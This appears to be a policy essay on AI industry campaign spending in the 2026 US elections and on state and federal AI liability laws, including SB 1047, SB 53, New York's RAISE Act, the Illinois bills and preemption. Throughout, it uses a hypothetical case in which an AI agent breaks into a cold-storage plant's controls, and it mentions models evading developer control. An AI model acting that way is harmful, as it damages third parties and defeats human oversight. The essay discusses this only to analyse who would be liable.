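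By Gage's count, groups that favour stronger AI rules outspent those that favour lighter ones in federal races, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, even though lobbying groups sympathetic to regulation often describe themselves as hopelessly outspent. Stan gives a higher combined total of $79 million, which is still only about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) recorded across decided congressional primaries and general elections. MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, paid out $471 million in 2026, according to its post-election *FEC Form 3X* (2026).

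### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest AI models. Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, announced campaigns for the US House in the same week, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Bores ran in New York's 12th District in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November, so the June 2026 primary was likely to decide the seat.

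Bores was one of nine candidates. Leading the Future started its campaign against him months before most voters were paying attention, and some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works with the immigration agency ICE. Bores tried to turn the attacks to his advantage. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, he argued that voters should elect him because he was willing to stand up to the industry's political influence.

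More AI money eventually went to supporting Bores than to opposing him. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, almost 30% of its total spending by mid-October. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $21.3 million combined, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million.

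Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. It is hard to say whether Bores would have won without the attacks. They may have taken votes from him in a crowded field, but they also made him far better known than most state legislators, and Lasher had local advantages unrelated to AI. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

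The result did little to advance the policy Leading the Future wanted. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. New York's governor had already signed the RAISE Act, so defeating Bores, its author, could not stop it. If Lasher votes in Congress much as Bores would have, the network will have spent $8.1 million with very little effect on legislation, unless the race frightened other legislators.

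### The November results

The AI networks spent much more cautiously in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. It also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, a choice that is hard to reconcile with the group's aim of light regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

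Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. Gage counts two more losses in competitive races, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina.

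Public First did better overall, and its results split by party. All four Democrats Gage lists won, while four of the five Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Wiener's victory in San Francisco is a partial exception, because the seat is safely Democratic and the national swing could not have decided who won it. Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, on top of earlier help. But he also had a long record in the city, so he might have won without the money.

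Two newer groups that want to make AI money unpopular, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The groups could claim 11 because both counted Jon Husted, the Republican whom Brown beat in Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and his is the only loss that the national swing clearly cannot explain.

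According to PaidForPolitics, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 decided two-candidate races, or 69%. But only 44% of the money backed winners, because the largest Republican groups spent heavily on races they lost. The main Senate Republican super PAC put just 3% of its $345 million behind winners, while its Democratic counterpart backed only winners. That gap is weak evidence that the Democratic group was much more skilful. Leading the Future's losses in November look much like those of other groups that backed Republicans in close races.

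It is harder to measure how much AI itself moved voters. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be true, because many people who care about an issue would have voted for the same party anyway.

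Campaigns evidently thought the issue was useful. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats ran paid advertising with messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and governors' races, after only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the industry and urges Democrats to keep using the message, so its view that the message worked deserves some caution. Still, its examples show a new risk for donors. In North Carolina, one advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout, who lost her race, for having the support of an AI super PAC.

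### Winning seats, changing laws and frightening legislators

These campaigns differed in how directly their spending could change the law. Proposition 22 was itself a statute, so winning the vote changed drivers' legal status. Fairshake and the AI networks could only help elect some of the 535 members of Congress, who then had to agree on a bill with each other and with the president. A network that mostly supports safe candidates who already agree with it can win nearly all its races and gain few or no votes for its bill.

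Technology money can also affect the law when it fails to win races, because the spending can frighten legislators who were never its targets. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the industry networks' purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Punishing one legislator is expensive, but it can also deter the others who see it happen. The $8.1 million spent against Bores comes to about $15,000 per member of Congress.

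Suppose a representative is considering whether to sponsor a strict liability bill for AI developers. She thinks sponsorship carries a 5% chance of provoking an $8 million campaign against her, which would lower her chance of re-election by ten percentage points. On average, then, sponsoring the bill lowers her chance by only half a point. But she could sponsor a veterans' health bill without that risk, and few of her voters may ever ask why she did not choose AI liability. A small threat can therefore keep a bill off the agenda if its potential sponsor only mildly prefers it.

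The threat is more credible in primaries. White found that about $31 million of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent in competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026 backed winners, whereas Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. A Democrat in a safe seat had no reason to fear Republican advertising in November, but she might reasonably fear a well-funded primary challenger, because far fewer people vote in primaries and party labels do not help them choose. Still, crypto groups failed to beat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary despite spending $10.3 million against her.

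Fairshake's backers wanted legislators to fear opposing crypto. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", a remark that White quotes in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She believes that much of the network's leverage came from this fear and that Brown's return has weakened it. Hashim predicts that members of Congress will also worry less about AI industry super PACs and may pass a bill with tough safety standards early in 2027. He thinks they could even consider strict liability for developers. President Trump could still veto any such bill.

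Direct evidence of deterrence is scarce because legislators who back down out of fear have good reason to give a different explanation. Researchers could test for it by comparing members who faced competitive primaries with similar members who did not, before and after the attacks on Bores began. If the threat worked, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI bills or accepted weaker liability clauses, neither of which would show up in election results.

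Spending by the other side can also intimidate politicians. After the election, Brad Carson, the head of Public First, said "We showed our might", which a legislator who doubts Anthropic's preferred rules could take as a warning. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI money "politically toxic", which would deter candidates from accepting the industry's help. Voters may welcome some of these pressures more than others, but in each case a small group of donors is trying to change how legislators act by showing what it can spend. Gage does not list AI personhood or welfare among the aims of any of the networks, so legislators working on those questions have had less reason to fear the networks or hope for their help.

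## State bills on developers' responsibility for harm

Congress has not settled who pays when a frontier model causes harm, so much of the argument over the wording of liability laws has taken place in the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue a lab for damages if the lab's carelessness contributed to a disaster, but the governor vetoed it. The frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then mainly require labs to publish safety plans and report accidents, and fines under these laws go to the state rather than to victims.

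### SB 1047 before and after Anthropic's letter

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms". These included weapons that cause mass casualties, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting by itself in ways that would be criminal for a human. The $200 million loss at the cold-storage plant would have fallen below the $500 million threshold, but three such losses caused by the same agent would probably have qualified together.

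Wiener had already softened the bill by April. An earlier version required the attorney general to sue violators, while the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) only allowed the attorney general to do so. Lobbying may have prompted this change, so the April text is an imperfect record of the bill before lobbying.

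In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes it listed. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state fine a lab for an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic thought the science was too young for officials to know what an adequate plan was. It proposed that labs write their own plans and that courts judge a plan's quality only after a catastrophe. If the plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe, the lab would share liability, even if a criminal customer was also to blame.

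The table compares the April text with Anthropic's requests and with the bill that the California Legislature passed in late August.

| Clause | April 2024 text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against dangerous capabilities or critical harms | Lab chooses the content; quality matters after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care"; quality of the plan is one factor |
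| Fines on developers | Up to 10% of development cost (excluding labour), then 30%, for any violation | Before harm, only for a missing, ignored or misdescribed plan, or an imminent catastrophe | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it | Secure storage instead | Not among the listed remedies |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
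| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Uniform public prices for AI models | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Required |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Remove | Included |

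In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original". It said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. The final bill was stricter than the April text in one respect, requiring an outside audit every year from 2026 rather than third-party audits only "as appropriate".

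Only the attorney general could have sued under the final bill, for damages as well as fines. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the lab could have been fined up to $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for a later one. To decide whether the lab had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers and whether the lab had followed it. A lab could not have used its terms of service to pass this liability to a customer such as the property manager. The bill left other law in place, so the plant's owner could still have sued for negligence.

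In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 as a whole and asked for no amendments. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because AI affects national security and competition with China, and it did not mention the bill's liability clauses. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did name three federal bills it supported, but by its own description they dealt with a federal safety institute, access to research resources, and education, so passing them instead of SB 1047 would have left the labs with no new liability.

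The August amendments did not win over most of the other opponents. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged that the bill had been amended "substantially" but still objected to its basic design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. The bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

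### Amodei's account of the negotiations

Amodei described his part in the bill in a long post in December 2026, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that Anthropic should now be judged by its actions. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, contains a full translation of the post. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state policy lead, signed the company's July letter, but Amodei says he wrote most of it. Amodei also says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, and had Anthropic's lawyers turn one into formal text. This took many hours of his day for several weeks.

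By his account, Anthropic had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 staff, did not yet count as large. He tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition and believes he nearly succeeded, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. An investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Amodei also called Newsom to repeat the company's position.

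The two letters support the parts of this story they cover. The evidence for the talks with other companies and the call to Newsom is Amodei's own account, given two years later while he was defending his company. He fairly describes the August letter as cautious support, but a governor looking for a reason to veto the bill could have found several in it. The letter warned of "overreach" by the attorney general and called some aspects of the bill "concerning or ambiguous".

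### What replaced liability in California and New York

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 run rate. The law omits SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care and its provision for damages.

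KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But in its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had said that any such law must require labs to be open about their safety plans, give them an incentive to make the plans work, such as stronger liability for catastrophes, and impose no unnecessary burdens. It warned that with openness alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 comes close to the law Anthropic warned about, although a lab that breaks its own published plan can be fined.

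Amodei says Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which Wiener used as one of his sources. By his account, Wiener then had to weaken the bill to get another large company, which Amodei does not name, to take a neutral position. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat labs as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows something similar only for incident reports, which state officials may let a lab file under an equivalent federal rule.

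Late changes also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered. Anthropic had unsuccessfully asked for contractors to be removed from that bill in 2024. Anthropic got the result it wanted in the 2025 law, but this does not prove that it asked again, since other companies had the same interest.

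New York's RAISE Act was weakened substantially after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred a lab from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. These cuts are harder to connect with a particular lab than the changes to SB 1047, where Anthropic's letter lists its requests clause by clause.

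If the agent in the cold-storage case had been built in California, SB 53 might help the plant's owner a little. A lab that had published a plan promising to run a certain test would find it hard to convince a jury that skipping the test was reasonable. But SB 53 requires the plan to cover only catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the plan might not cover an accident of this size.

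### Two labs and two bills in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" caused by its model if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish its safety policies. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) notes that the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would probably include those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI supported the bill, and PPC Land described its support as a notable shift because the company had until then concentrated on opposing restrictive bills.

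SB 3444's liability shield would have applied only to the worst disasters. If an AI agent caused $20 billion of damage because its developer carelessly skipped a test that other labs run, ordinary negligence law would let the victims collect damages from the developer. SB 3444 would have required them to prove that skipping the test was reckless. The developer would still have owed damages for a smaller accident caused by the same mistake.

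Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would require labs to publish plans for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks, and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The child-safety liability would probably have cost OpenAI much more than Anthropic, because OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT while Anthropic requires users of Claude to be adults. Anthropic's support for a bill that could cost it money is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if both labs faced similar liability.

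Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said that 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question he described did not mention the bill's conditions, and support for an exemption might have been higher if it had. The official record lists no action on the bill after February 18, when it was referred to a committee on AI and social media, though PPC Land mentions a committee deadline of April 24.

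Illinois did pass a frontier safety bill that spring, SB 315. It resembles SB 53 but adds independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of SB 315's main duties includes no equivalent of SB 3261's liability for harm to children. Amodei calls SB 315 the strongest such law in the country and says that Anthropic played a key part in getting it passed. He says the company also promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

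### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which is much shorter than the safety laws, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the cold-storage case, neither the lab nor the property manager could use the defense that the agent decided on its own to break into the plant's controls.

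The law does not make either of them automatically liable. They could still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that someone else was more to blame. AB 316 matters most for future cases. As agents act with less supervision, defendants will be more tempted to argue that "the AI did it", and Californian courts no longer have to decide whether to accept that defence.

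### Six similar chatbot bills

Early in 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho introduced bills on chatbot safety that closely resembled a new Oregon law. The rules typically require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human and to avoid encouraging suicide, with extra protections for children. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found three differences from Oregon's law that, in critics' view, would help companies:

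- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. A teenager talking to a chatbot inside a social media app could therefore have less protection than one using a separate chatbot app.
- The bills restricted lawsuits by victims. In the strictest versions only the state attorney general could enforce the rules, so a harmed child's parents would have to rely on other law.
- The rules for children applied only when a company had a certain level of knowledge about a user's age. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only minors who held accounts.

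The evidence about who wrote the bills is circumstantial. They all drew on Oregon's law, so their resemblance proves little by itself, but five legislatures are unlikely to have invented the same exemption independently. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers.

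That shows that Google helped shape at least some of the bills, but not that it wrote the text they share. Legislators also copy from each other, so a sponsor in Idaho may have used Arizona's version. The Chamber of Progress objected to the rules about users' ages, arguing that Hawaii's version could push companies to verify ages or collect excessive data. That is some evidence that the industry did not write every clause, although Google may not share its trade group's view.

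By mid-March, Hawaii's and Georgia's bills had passed their state senates and Arizona's had passed its House. Nebraska's seemed likely to die in committee. Advocates in Colorado were pressing for amendments to remove the exemptions.

### The case for narrower liability

Labs have a serious argument for limiting their liability. A general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users, and its developer cannot predict everything they will do with it. Anthropic accepted in a July 2024 letter that courts would rightly refuse to blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop. After a disaster, a jury might decide that a lab should have foreseen a misuse that its engineers had reasonably missed. Fear of such a verdict could lead labs to withhold useful models or to refuse legitimate questions from doctors and security researchers.

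Negligence law already covers only foreseeable kinds of harm, so a shield like SB 3444's would matter most when a lab could have foreseen the harm and was careless anyway. Anthropic's letter also explained that the laptop comparison fails because a lab can train its model to refuse to help a terrorist, which is impossible with a laptop. The lab should therefore have a duty to look for catastrophic misuses and take reasonable steps against them.

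Suppose a $10 million test would halve a 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster. The test would prevent $100 million of damage on average. A lab that is liable for harm caused by its carelessness has a strong reason to run the test, but a lab that is liable only for recklessness might skip it to save the $10 million.

The problem is harder for open-weight developers, who lose control of a model once they release it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that SB 1047 would disadvantage open-source models, and Representative Zoe Lofgren raised similar concerns in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Under the final bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for a copy modified by someone else, unless they spent more than $10 million on further training and passed a computing threshold. They would then have become the developer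 of a new model.

The bill made some allowance for developers who publish their models' weights. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and developers were not responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Supporters could add that an irreversible release calls for more care beforehand. But if reasonable care meant never publishing a model's weights, researchers and small companies would lose access to them, which would be a real drawback even if withholding them were the right decision.

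The last argument is that nobody can insure against AI disasters at a sensible price. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are few. Thousands of customers may also depend on one model, so a single flaw could lead them all to claim at once. But when the law shields the lab, the losses fall on people like the plant's owner, who know far less about the model and may find insurance even harder to buy.

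In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited what nuclear reactor operators would owe after an accident and in return required them to carry insurance. Later amendments also required all operators to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. A similar AI law could cap a lab's liability and still guarantee victims some money. SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability in return for published policies, but would not have made them pay into a fund for victims.

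### Applying the test for capture to SB 1047

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a critic who alleges capture has to prove that the industry intended to move the law away from the public interest and succeeded. The intent to change SB 1047 is easy to show, because Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted and OpenAI asked for the bill to fail. There is also good evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill. The committee amended it about three weeks after Anthropic's July letter, several changes matched the company's requests, and Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

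It is much harder to show that those changes were against the public interest. Compared with existing negligence law, the final bill would still have increased what a careless lab might have to pay. Unlike the April text, though, it would not have let the state fine a lab for an inadequate safety plan before anyone was hurt or in imminent danger. People who think officials can recognize a dangerously poor plan will see that as a loss for the public, but people who share Anthropic's view of the science will not. A critic would have to show that officials can recognize such a plan before calling the amendments capture.

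The veto is a stronger candidate for an example of the labs' influence, since it gave most of the industry what it wanted and left the labs with no new duties. But Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered too few models, and members of Congress from his own party had also urged him to reject it. Amodei's post is the most striking evidence for the critics. If he is right that the bill could not survive unless a large AI company accepted it, then those companies together nearly had a veto over Californian law. However, this is one participant's reading of the politics, which he offered as a reason for compromise.

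Amodei also wrote that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics' application of the idea to AI makes little sense. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, responded with a six-step description of capture that starts with chief executives drafting the laws that regulate them. That first step fits SB 1047 poorly because Amodei drafted alternatives to a bill that already existed. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the bill originated partly with an acquaintance of the blog's author who explained the risks of AI to a state senator.

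Carpenter and Moss also require the shift to happen repeatedly, and later bills provide some evidence that it did. California replaced a duty of care with disclosure, and New York cut its maximum fines by 90%. But Illinois added audits and did not adopt the shield that OpenAI supported, and California removed a defence that labs might have used. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators may also have chosen disclosure because they thought it was the most they could get signed.

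## The fight over a federal law that would override the states

Congress could override many of the state laws described above with a single clause, and some of the largest AI companies have asked for such a clause since early 2025. That year the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and President Trump later tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. In 2026 two House members proposed a three-year freeze. Congress has enacted neither proposal, and by December 2026 the leading bills would have let states keep stricter rules.

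Preemption can set a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, or a "ceiling", which stops states from demanding more. Congress can also forbid state rules without writing any federal ones, as the ten-year ban would have done.

### Why one federal law is worth many state victories

Suppose ten states are each considering a strict liability statute for AI developers. Each statute has a 20% chance of passing and would cost a lab $50 million a year in damages. Defeating the bill in one state would save the lab an expected $10 million a year. A federal law that overrode all ten would save an expected $100 million a year, and it would also block such statutes in the 40 states that have not proposed one yet.

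Safety rules work differently, because a lab usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a test, customers in Texas benefit too, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule everywhere. If the ten bills were safety bills with independent 20% chances, the chance that at least one passed would be 89%. The lab would then have to follow that state's law even if it had defeated the other nine bills.

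State victories also may not last, because a legislator can bring back a defeated bill the next year. Removing a federal override would take another act of Congress, which opponents could block at any stage.

There is also a public-interest argument for preemption. Dean Ball has written a model federal statute based on the idea that differing state rules on how developers design, train and release models burden interstate commerce, especially for start-ups and open-source projects. The statute would still let states regulate how people use AI and would preserve their general laws, including the common law, the judge-made rules behind most negligence claims.

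So far, this argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that labs should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois overlap heavily. A lab that met the strictest deadline and audit rule among them would mostly comply with all three. The argument would be much stronger if states began to impose conflicting requirements.

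### From a ten-year ban to an executive order

The House put the ten-year ban into President Trump's budget package in May 2025. A budget package was attractive because the Senate can pass it with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around the rule, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the ban to broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

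Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support and moved to delete the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on July 1. That margin overstates the opposition to the ban, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November to oppose a ban. The defence bill went ahead without one.

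Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order used indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The order did not change who would pay for the damage in the cold-storage case. States also kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and Illinois passed its own frontier AI law the following spring.

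Some Republicans wanted to combine preemption with new liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026. The draft would require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but expressly let states give people greater protection, so it might leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place.

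### The three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered a more conventional bargain, in which large labs would take on federal duties in exchange for the three-year freeze on state laws about model development. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the freeze could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

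The draft would have limited victims' rights to sue less than it limited states' power to legislate. According to McGuireWoods, it would not "abridge or alter state common-law remedies", and companies should not expect relief from product liability claims. The status of special state liability statutes for developers would still have been in doubt.

The federal duties were broader than the state ones in some respects. Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk must involve deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft left out that condition, so a series of smaller accidents might count. Labs would also have had to report some safety incidents that had not yet harmed anyone.

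In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the part of the draft that dealt with frontier labs as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. The bill required independent evaluations and set standards for the evaluators. It also kept the override of state frontier laws, with an exception for child safety. Andrew Freedman, whose organization, Fathom, promotes independent verification of AI, supported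 the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with AI better than fixed rules.

The fight then moved to the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators there were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days after the article appeared, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen urged senators to set strong minimum standards and let states go further. The coalition's letter, which was published by one of its signatories (ARI, 2026), warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

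None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The delay was a defeat for labs trying to get rid of state laws.

### What the labs have asked for

In March 2025, before the ten-year ban existed, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states. Google asked the same month for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It also argued that developers often cannot see how customers use their models and should not be liable for misuse. Lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly pressed senators to keep the ten-year ban.

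OpenAI has since taken a firmer public line on liability. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law called for liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI had supported SB 3444, the proposed liability shield in Illinois. The two positions are narrowly compatible, because that shield had conditions and so was not "blanket". The institute objects that the blueprint doesn't turn its liability principle into a workable standard. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would accept paying for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness.

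Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban, and Amodei says the company spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting the worst attempts at preemption. In June 2026 Anthropic said that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). A federal bill that copied Anthropic's proposal would meet that condition, even if some state had stricter rules or was about to pass them.

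### Anthropic's confidential draft

Anthropic wrote such a bill, and *Politico* published it on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had been promoting to lawmakers since June.

The government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block an agent likely to cause $800 million in damage, four times the loss at the cold-storage plant, unless it also threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

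Even above the threshold, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

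Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the labs and their models. They would have to report any imminent risk above the threshold within 72 hours of finding it. The labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The draft also set no licensing standards and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

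**State law.** The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Hashim reads the draft as also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act did not do. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

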